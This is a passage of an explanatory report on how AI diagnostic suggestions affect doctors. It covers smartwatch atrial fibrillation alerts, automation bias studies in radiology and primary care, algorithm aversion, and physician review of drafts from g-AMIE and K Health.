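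These figures also describe patients who bring the information with them. A doctor can more easily overlook a document that arrived in the file overnight than a phone that a patient is holding out. In the AMIE clinic study, doctors left some of the chatbot's transcripts unread even though they had received them before the appointment.

Reading time is an obstacle. Chatbots often write long answers, so a patient's conversation with one might run to 3,000 words. A doctor reading 250 words a minute would need 12 minutes, most of a 15-minute appointment. If 5 of the day's 20 patients send a conversation that long, reading them all takes an hour. A doctor without a spare hour will skim them, read only the conclusions, or leave them until after the visit.

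Doctors may also see a result without recording it in the patient's notes. A study of Apple Watch users at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, included 33 patients who had recorded their own electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity that the watch interprets automatically. In 10 of the 33 cases, the notes didn't include the watch's interpretation. The doctors may have read it and found it unhelpful, but another doctor reading the notes couldn't tell.

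An unread result can be worse than one the patient never sent. A patient who knows the clinic has the chatbot's list may assume the doctor has read it, and take silence as agreement. If the doctor doesn't mention a serious condition on the list, the patient may conclude that the doctor has ruled it out.

### False alarms that do arrive

The best-measured false alarms come from consumer watches. The Apple Watch uses a light-based sensor to detect changes in blood flow with each heartbeat. If the pulse looks irregular, the watch takes more readings and alerts the user only after four of them confirm the first. The alert is an AI-generated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and it tells users without a previous diagnosis to talk to their doctor.

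The alerts are fairly accurate when checked against an ECG recorded at the same time. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* summarises the Apple Heart Study, which monitored 419,297 people who had not reported having atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, 0.52% received an alert. The researchers then mailed out ECG patches, and 34% of the 450 people who returned usable recordings had atrial fibrillation. Some of the other 66% may also have had it when they were alerted, because the rhythm can come and go, and participants wore the patch after the alert, for at most a week. When the watch gave another alert while someone was wearing a patch, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time.

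Even a low alert rate produces many visits when millions of people wear a device. According to Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse*, 57% of the Apple Heart Study participants who got an alert reported seeking care from a local provider. At those rates, a million users would receive 5,200 alerts in about four months and make nearly 3,000 visits.

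Wyatt and colleagues searched Mayo Clinic notes from the first four months after Apple released the feature, from December 2018 to April 2019, and found 264 patients who had come in after their watch detected an abnormal pulse. Doctors made a diagnosis that called for action, such as atrial fibrillation or another rhythm disorder, in 30 of them (11.4%). The notes explicitly mentioned an alert for only 41 patients, 6 of whom (15%) had an actionable diagnosis. Of the 15 patients who had an alert but no symptoms, one had an actionable diagnosis.

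Doctors ran tests on 192 patients to find those 30 diagnoses. About 60% of all 264 patients had a standard ECG, which takes minutes. But 39% wore a portable heart monitor, 24% had a chest X-ray, 23% had blood tests and 23% had an ultrasound of the heart. The tests a patient had depended heavily on where they first went.

| Test | Primary care (90 patients) | Cardiology (101 patients) | Emergency department (42 patients) |
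|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ECG | 57% | 55% | 90% |
| Portable heart monitor | 48% | 33% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 18% | 18% | 62% |
| Blood tests | 13% | 15% | 71% |

Emergency patients were probably sicker on average, which would explain some of the difference. But 61% of patients without symptoms also had tests, compared with 79% of those with symptoms.

The remaining 234 patients did not necessarily receive false alerts. Two-thirds of all the patients had symptoms and might have seen a doctor anyway. Others may have opened the heart-rate app themselves without receiving an alert, and a brief follow-up can miss a rhythm that comes and goes. Many patients were also using the feature in ways it wasn't designed for. About 22% had already been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, so their doctors may have learned nothing new from an accurate alert. The minimum age was 22, but 9% of patients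 were younger.

A smartwatch can also detect rhythm disorders that ordinary monitoring misses. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* describes 41 young patients with confirmed rhythm disorders. In 29 of them, the watch's findings led doctors to investigate and make a new diagnosis. A conventional portable monitor had detected nothing in 10 of the patients who wore one, perhaps because their hearts were beating normally at the time. The study included only patients with a disorder, so it shows that alerts can be valuable but not how many children had tests that found no disorder.

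Doctors can check an irregular-pulse alert with a quick, cheap test. But a chatbot may list five possible causes of tiredness that no single test can tell apart, and the doctor then has to decide which to pursue.

### Bringing the whole conversation

Doctors who welcome chatbot answers often ask to see the conversation as well as the conclusion. In the InSight+ article, David Fraile-Navarro, who trained as a GP and researches generative AI at Macquarie University in Sydney, tells patients, "Bring me the conversation." Reading it together can show what the patient typed and where the chatbot went wrong. Fraile-Navarro then explains what the chatbot couldn't do, such as examine the patient, and turns its suggestions into a plan for tests.

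Jordan Dale, a hospital doctor and the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist in Texas, asks patients to take him through their exchange with the AI tool. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), he describes patients who arrived with an AI diagnosis that differed from his. Their questions to the tool had left out their full list of medicines. He has also asked whether the pain goes away with a particular movement. He argues that patients tend to enter whatever is easy to type, while doctors follow a set pattern of questions. Participants in the Oxford trial made the same kind of omission.

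In these discussions, Kirkpatrick first acknowledges the work the patient has done, then asks what they entered and why they turned to AI. Next she compares the AI's answer with the patient's history, the examination and Australian guidelines, because many models are trained largely on American data and their recommendations may not fit local practice. She and the patient then agree on a plan.

The main objection is that a short visit leaves no time to review AI-generated diagnoses. HIT Consultant reports that 83% of providers in Zocdoc's survey had needed to correct misinformation that a patient got from AI, and 63% said that doing so took more time in the appointment. In the Polish survey, 16% of the patients who hadn't told their doctor about the AI gave lack of time as a reason. Correcting a chatbot's mistakes also leaves less time to examine the patient.

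Reading the patient's own messages first would shorten the task, because the omissions Dale describes would show up there. In the invented 3,000-word conversation, those messages might total 300 words, which would take little more than a minute to read. The doctor would also need to read the chatbot's final answer, in case it included conditional advice the patient didn't follow. This shortcut is untested, and it works only if the doctor knows the conversation exists, which the doctor can find out by asking the patient.

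## How a suggested diagnosis changes the doctor's judgement

A doctor who hears that a chatbot has suggested pneumonia has to judge that suggestion, usually while still working out what is wrong. Doctors tend to have a possible diagnosis in mind within seconds of hearing a complaint, and they can weigh only a few at a time. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, trace this finding to classic studies by Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka. A diagnosis that a patient reads out in the first minute can become one of the few the doctor considers.

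### From the first idea to the final diagnosis

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells his family doctor that he has been constipated for six weeks. The diagnosis the doctor thinks of first affects which questions the doctor asks, and therefore what the doctor learns about him. A doctor who first thinks of irritable bowel syndrome will probably ask about bloating, diet and stress, while one who first thinks of bowel cancer will ask about weight loss, blood in the stool and relatives with the disease.

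The first idea also affects how a doctor weighs the answers. If the man says his stomach pain comes and goes, the first doctor may count that in favour of irritable bowel, although it is compatible with cancer too. Each fact that seems to fit makes the doctor more certain, and a doctor who feels certain enough stops asking questions. The first doctor may stop before asking the questions that would have raised the possibility of cancer, and so never rule it out.

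An outside suggestion can help by adding a condition the doctor hadn't thought of. Kostopoulou and colleagues in London built a tool that, at the start of a consultation, listed diagnoses to consider based on the patient's age, sex, risk factors and main symptom. In three studies, two with written cases and one with actors playing patients, family doctors who saw such lists made more accurate diagnoses, without significantly longer consultations or more tests.

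Kourtidis and colleagues, from the same group, then tried to find out why the lists worked. They expected a list to make doctors less sure of their first idea and so more willing to keep looking. Three online experiments with family doctors in England gave little support to this explanation.

In the first study, 194 doctors each read two short cases, one about chest pain and one about breathlessness. They gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one of the cases, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses, which they couldn't skip for ten seconds. They then read ambiguous new findings and could change their minds. They changed their minds in 50% of cases with a list and 47% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some doctors complained that the lists were long and confusing.

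The second experiment, with 248 doctors, used a shorter list of 12 diagnoses. Doctors could ask for up to seven more facts about the patient and rated how strongly each fact supported their diagnosis. The researchers had chosen these facts to be uninformative. With a list, doctors rated the facts as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The list usually included the doctor's own diagnosis, which may have reassured them.

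The third experiment tested that explanation by removing the most likely diagnosis from the list. The table covers only doctors who had started with that diagnosis.

| What the doctor saw | Doctors who changed their diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No list | 18.0% |
| A list that included the doctor's diagnosis | 9.4% |
| A list that left it out | 18.9% |

Doctors changed their minds about half as often when the list included their own diagnosis as when it didn't. Those whose diagnosis was missing changed their minds as often as doctors who had no list. A chatbot's list of "bronchitis, asthma, pneumonia" could likewise make a doctor who already suspects bronchitis less likely to reconsider, even though any reasonable list for a cough would include it.

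The doctors' own certainty mattered more than the lists. In the second experiment, for each extra point of certainty, doctors asked for about 8% fewer facts, rated each fact about half a point more supportive, and had roughly a third lower odds of changing the diagnosis. At that rate, a doctor who starts at 9 out of 10 would ask for about 30% fewer facts than one who starts at 5. High certainty may do harm, because Kourtidis and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors' confidence did not match their accuracy.

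Doctors also held on to reassuring diagnoses more firmly than alarming ones. After seeing the extra facts, doctors who had started with a harmless diagnosis became 1.2 points more certain of it, while those who had started with a serious one became 0.4 points less certain. This may be partly good reasoning, since the supposedly neutral facts included a normal heart tracing and no blood in the stool, which are slight evidence against heart disease and cancer.

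The earlier successes still hold despite these experiments. In the earlier studies, doctors saw the list before committing to an answer, and those who worked on written cases asked an average of 19 questions rather than choosing from seven. Notes from the consultations with actors also suggest that doctors used the lists, since doctors without one recorded mostly findings related to their final diagnosis, while doctors with one recorded other findings too. A list seems more likely to widen the search when the doctor has the time and freedom to follow it up.

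### What a wrong suggestion does

The lists in those experiments were broad, and most included the correct diagnosis. A tool that gives a single wrong diagnosis can affect a doctor's judgement much more.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

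| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was, which could lead to extra scans or a biopsy for a healthy woman.

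The experiment did not include a round without suggestions, so the drop from 80% to 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A calculation shows why the missing baseline matters. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would get 65% right alone, an invented figure, and would get 80% right after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. The suggestions improve the total only if the share of them that is correct exceeds

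(65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 75%.

In the main set of 40 images, 70% of the suggestions were correct, so this radiologist would have done slightly better without them. A tool that is right 95% of the time would raise the same radiologist's accuracy to 77%, even though they would still follow most of its mistakes. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that systems in clinical use make errors far less often than this simulated one did, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway a radiologist, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

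Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals much less accurate than they were with no advice. They also cite evidence that people defer more to suggestions that are harder to check.

Experience gave better protection against wrong AI suggestions in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst, with and without an AI that marked suspicious spots. Some of the marks were false alarms, such as a harmless variation in the shape of a vessel. The inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers called them normal in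 19 of 30 readings both times. This may be because a reader who knows the anatomy can see that a marked vessel is harmless, whereas a BI-RADS category in breast imaging is a matter of degree and offers nothing so definite to check.

#### When the AI leaves something out

A doctor can also miss a problem because the AI fails to mention it. Researchers at the University of Nottingham tracked the eye movements of ten mammogram readers, who read 60 cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), the tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. Readers typically caught 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

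False marks did less damage. In the 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared the image more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). In one published example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The tool displayed a suspicion score beside each mark, and the highest in that example was 35%, so the low scores may have reassured the readers. The researchers suggest developers should worry most about missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks.

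There were few readers, and the test contained far more cancers and AI errors than ordinary screening does. The result is still relevant to a chatbot's list of diagnoses, because if a condition isn't on the list, a patient or doctor could take that as a sign that the AI had ruled it out.

#### Whether training protects doctors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

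NEJM AI published the trial in 2026. In the preprint, doctors who received unaltered advice had an average diagnostic reasoning score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received advice with the errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, and it was 18.3 points for the diagnosis that doctors put first. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the errors probably lowered scores in those cases by more than these averages.

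NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to use the AI, although they didn't have to. Making the advice optional therefore did not prevent the harm. All the doctors had taken the training. Untrained doctors might have done worse, so the trial can't show that the training was useless.

Doctors also cannot rely on feeling unsure to warn them that the AI may be wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, an experiment on diagnosing autism in children, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference was just short of statistically significant, and their confidence did not match the AI's accuracy.

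#### From a wrong belief to a wrong action

A doctor who accepts a computer's wrong diagnosis may prescribe treatment the patient doesn't need. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or to prevent clots, which can cause bleeding.

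An AI suggestion can change what a doctor recommends without changing the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, trainees who had placed the image in the correct BI-RADS category still changed their recommended next step to match the AI in 19.4% of cases. Trainees chose the wrong category but the right next step in only 4.3% of cases.

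### Whether explanations help

An explanation should help if doctors follow wrong suggestions because they can't see where they came from. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting an LLM's answer. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, and every case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. GPT-4 produced the advice, and the researchers did not correct its mistakes. A control group worked without AI.

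| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, but part of the advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to set out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning still did better than those given the other formats. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which the advice in all three formats was equally right or equally wrong, but they note that this excludes the cases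 where the format could have made the most difference.

The ranked list produced the most worrying result. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for a single diagnosis and 30% for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 made its errors on different sets of cases in the three formats, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap. The result is still surprising because doctors use ranked lists to keep alternatives in view. A list with a reason beside each entry may look as though the diagnoses have already been compared. Symptom checkers such as Isabel also return ranked lists.

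Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed the model's diagnosis about as often when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct. If the radiologists had been checking the reasoning closely, a faulty explanation should have put them off more often. This makes the study's conclusion that reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors less certain.

Sánchez is sceptical of AI explanations in general. Many are approximations that the software produces after it has made its prediction, so they may not reflect how it reached the answer. Two methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation could therefore increase a doctor's trust in right and wrong answers alike. An explanation is most useful when it contains a claim that the doctor can check against the patient, such as "the pain is worse on breathing in", which is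 easy to confirm by asking.

### Advice during a simulated consultation

In most of these experiments, doctors read a finished case, but in a real visit the doctor is still asking questions when a suggestion appears, so it can change what the doctor finds out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to this situation. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, a second AI system listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

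Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, their list included the correct diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was correct 57.0% of the time with the AI and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the AI.

Because the system also worked in the background, the researchers could see how often doctors agreed with suggestions that they hadn't seen.

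| Share of all consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched | AI visible | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A correct AI suggestion | 52.1% | 39.2% |
| A wrong AI suggestion | 20.7% | 15.8% |

Doctors who could see the AI's suggestions agreed more often with both correct and incorrect ones, but the increase was larger for correct ones. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations, compared with 40% for doctors who could not. Much of this agreement therefore came from cases that misled the doctor and the AI independently. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 3 points lower to 37 points higher among doctors who saw the suggestion, so it is unclear from this trial how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

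The same misleading symptom can lead a doctor and an AI to make the same mistake independently. This makes automation bias harder to measure from patient records, because a hospital that finds a shared mistake can't assume the doctor copied the AI. It also makes a doctor's agreement with a chatbot weaker confirmation than a patient might think.

The AI appeared to help most in hard cases. Accuracy with the AI was 44 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases but 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. When a doctor would already get the answer right, a suggestion adds little and can distract. But the researchers had ranked the cases by how well doctors did without the AI. Some cases would have landed in the hardest group partly because those doctors happened to do badly, and a second group of doctors would tend to do better on them with or without the AI. The reverse effect would exaggerate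 the harm in the easiest group. Cusacovich and colleagues treat both results as hypotheses to test.

The comparison also favoured the AI, because the doctors without it could not look anything up or ask a colleague. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool. The doctors with the AI did not do significantly better than the AI's suggestions alone would have done.

### When doctors ignore a correct suggestion

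Besides deferring to a wrong answer, a doctor can see the right answer and reject it. The best-known evidence is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial that gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored each doctor's list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

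Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The plausible range for the difference was from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so doctors with access to it gained almost nothing from a tool that far outscored them. They didn't save much time either, averaging 519 seconds a case compared with 565 for doctors without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes.

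The trial did not measure why. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted them. The last two explanations would fit what Kourtidis and colleagues saw among doctors who were certain early. A doctor who asks poor questions, however, may never see the correct answer. GPT-4 scored 92% on the researchers' prepared prompt, which is weak evidence of how it would answer a hurried question that left out half the case.

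The result is now partly out of date. A follow-up trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), gave 92 doctors five cases about tests and treatment and revealed the information in stages, as it would emerge in a clinic. Cusacovich and colleagues report that doctors with GPT-4 improved modestly in that trial. They also cite newer trials which suggest that doctors gain more after training in the use of AI, or when the work is organised around the AI's contribution. LLMs have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, so a suggestion that a doctor ignores is now more likely to have been right.

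Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is known to be more accurate. Medical Economics reports that it appears in about 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a senior radiologist said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier detection tools and might therefore distrust newer ones.

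The same doctor can accept wrong AI advice in one case and reject correct advice in another. A radiologist might accept a wrong category for a borderline image, which offers little evidence either way, and reject a correct warning about an image that looks obviously normal. Patients need doctors who can tell good advice from bad. A campaign that simply urges doctors to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

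### When the patient supplies the diagnosis

In all the experiments above, researchers showed doctors the suggestion, usually as the output of a professional tool. None tested suggestions that came from patients. Their estimates of how much doctors defer may therefore not apply to diagnoses that patients supply, and there are several reasons to expect doctors to dismiss those more often.

One reason is the AI's track record. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had just seen the system get ten images right in a row. Doctors are likely to have had a worse experience with patients' chatbots, because the chatbot errors they see are mostly false alarms. After several false alarms, a doctor may give little thought to the next patient's warning.

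Hospital software usually works from the patient's record, while a chatbot may have been given only two sentences, which the doctor often hasn't seen. It is reasonable for doctors to trust a chatbot's answer less when they don't know what it was asked.

Status may matter as well. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, which suggests that they were responding to apparent expertise more than to the machine itself. A patient who passes on a chatbot's answer has neither an expert's title nor a hospital's endorsement, so the doctor may treat the answer as an expression of the patient's worry. If the patient brings it up after the doctor has given a different diagnosis, it can also sound like a challenge, and by then the doctor is more certain.

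Some scepticism is justified, and a calculation can show how much. Take 200 patients with a sore, swollen calf, again with invented numbers, and suppose that 10 of them have a blood clot. A chatbot names a clot as the likeliest cause for 8 of those 10, but also for 38 of the other 190. Among the 46 patients who arrive with that answer, the chance of a clot is

8 ÷ (8 + 38) ≈ 17%.

Before the AI suggested a clot in the leg, the estimated chance of one was 5%. A doctor who dismisses the suggestion leaves the estimate at 5%, while one who defers to it treats the clot as almost certain. The estimate should be somewhere in between. The suggestion is more likely to be wrong than right, but it more than triples the probability of a clot, which is a good reason to examine the leg again and order a test.

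If the patients had instead asked, "Could this be a clot?", and the chatbot tended to agree, it might name a clot for 9 of the 10 who have one and for 133 of the 190 who don't. Only 9 in 142 of the patients given that answer, or about 6%, would have a clot, so the suggestion would be almost useless. The two screenshots could look identical, but a doctor who asks to see the question can tell them apart. A doctor who distrusts all chatbots will ignore the useful suggestion too.

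The closest real-world evidence comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in which patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from a doctor's notes whether the patient had used PreA, and it did little better than guessing. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, but the same result could appear if doctors had paid the assessments little attention. Because the trial supplied the chatbot, the doctors also had more reason to trust it than an app the patient had chosen.

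Patients can also push a doctor in the opposite direction. Unlike a mark on a scan, a patient can insist or go elsewhere. The Polish survey showed that many AI users ask for extra tests or a second opinion. A doctor who is sure that a headache comes from tension may still order a brain scan because a chatbot's answer frightened the patient. The trainee radiologists who kept the right category but changed the next step acted similarly, though no patient was pressing them.

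## Sign-off before the patient sees the diagnosis

With sign-off, patients see a diagnosis only after a doctor has approved it, so doctors don't face pressure from patients frightened by a chatbot's answer. But doctors are still subject to automation bias because they start from a finished draft. Patients' safety depends on whether doctors correct the wrong drafts without changing the right ones.

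### An interview without a diagnosis

Google researchers built a version of AMIE for this arrangement called g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its main rule, which is that the chatbot may ask the patient questions but may not give individual medical advice. Such advice includes a diagnosis and any recommendation tailored to that patient, such as a test, a drug or a referral.

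Suppose a woman writes that her stomach has hurt after meals for two weeks. The chatbot first asks about the pain, her past illnesses, her medicines and her family. Once it has enough information to list the possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help narrow the list, such as whether the pain spreads to her right shoulder, but it doesn't show her the list. It then summarises her answers, invites corrections and tells her a doctor will read the transcript. A second AI program checks each reply before she sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. When one patient in the trial asked whether the problem could be cancer, the chatbot answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

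After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a format doctors already use. The letters stand for what the patient reports (subjective), what someone has measured or observed (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). g-AMIE also drafts a message that tells the patient the diagnosis and plan.

The doctor sees all of this on one review screen, which Google designed with help from ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The interview is already over by then, so no doctor has to be on standby while the patient types.

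Read strictly, the rule against advice would stop the chatbot from telling a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. A clinic using such a system would need an exception for emergencies, or a doctor who reads every note within minutes.

### What the reviewing doctors changed

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in 60 written scenarios, with actors playing the patients by text. Each actor went through the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with a primary care doctor early in their career, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or a machine had done the interview, and independent doctors rated the results. An AI grader compared the diagnoses with the known answers.

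| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Scenarios in which edits failed to improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text, though this is an estimate because the consultation time came from an earlier study. Reviewers found the work demanding. The AI's notes were much longer than the human clinicians' and took slightly longer to review.

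The doctors' review rarely improved the diagnosis. Based on the percentages, their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnostic quality in 4 of 60 scenarios, reduced it in 13 (21.7%), and left it unchanged in 43. Many of those 43 diagnoses may not have needed fixing. The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career doctors' scenarios and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'.

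Part of this contrast could be a statistical effect, which Vedadi and colleagues also mention, because diagnoses that start out good have more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers also often edited for other reasons. They added urgent referrals, corrected details the patient had never mentioned, and shortened the text. Some deleted g-AMIE's reasons for its differential diagnosis, which might lower a rater's score without putting a patient at risk.

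Some edits mattered more, as in one scenario where g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor can catch that kind of mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. In interviews and examples, the researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected invented details. But the independent raters thought the reviewer had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

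Vedadi and colleagues state the trial's limits. Actors played the patients, the scenarios had known answers, and text leaves out much of what a doctor notices in a room. The reviewers had no training for the task. Several wanted to contact the patient themselves or arrange more urgent care, but the screen gave them only two options. The human interviewers worked under a rule that forbade part of their normal job, so the comparison probably makes them look worse than they are.

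### Why the same reviewer can help one system and harm another

Some arithmetic explains how an experienced doctor can make a good system worse. The number of correct diagnoses after review is

correct drafts + wrong drafts repaired − correct drafts spoiled.

A reviewer who improves the results of one AI system can worsen those of a more accurate one. In an invented example, a system gets 80 of 100 draft diagnoses right, and a reviewer repairs 30% of the wrong drafts but spoils 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer repairs 6 and spoils 4, so the number correct rises to 82. If the system gets 95 right, the same reviewer repairs an average of 1.5 and spoils 4.75, so the number correct falls to about 92. To break even, the reviewer's repair rate would have to be 4 times the spoiling rate with the first system and 19 times with the second.

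This counts all errors equally, which a clinic wouldn't. If the errors doctors introduce mostly confuse one harmless cause of a cough with another, while the errors they correct include a missed heart attack, the review is worth having even when it lowers the total number of correct diagnoses.

*AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomized trial of reports on nerve and muscle tests, found that doctors made up for a weak AI's mistakes, but its help did not improve their reports. The AI's reports alone scored 0.70, while doctors scored 0.94 with or without it.

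*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports the opposite case. Clinicians diagnosed ear images themselves and then saw a strong AI's answer, which differed from theirs in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer 395 times, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. The 104 times they rejected it, they were usually wrong, with only 31.7% of final diagnoses correct. Professors who rejected it did somewhat better, at 42.3%. The rejected suggestions probably included more of the hard images, so the AI may have done worse on them too.

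#### Review in virtual urgent care

Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied 461 real patient visits to a virtual urgent care service run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system. The service used software from K Health. A chatbot interviewed the patient, the software proposed a diagnosis and treatment, and a doctor then saw the patient by video and made the final decision. The AI's first recommendation matched the doctor's final one in 56.8% of visits. Other doctors rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating doctors' in 67.1%. They rated the AI's better in 20.8% of visits, the treating doctors' better in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest.

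Zeltzer and colleagues didn't know whether the doctors had looked at the AI's recommendations, so many of the differences may not have been edits. The results therefore don't establish that doctors made the AI's drafts worse nearly twice as often as they improved them. The raters also knew which recommendation came from the AI. The study left out visits in which the software's confidence was too low to make a recommendation, which are the visits where a doctor is most likely to be needed.

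The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its first choice 60.9% of the time. The clinicians could see the list before they chose, so their agreement partly reflects its influence on them, which a larger sample would not correct.

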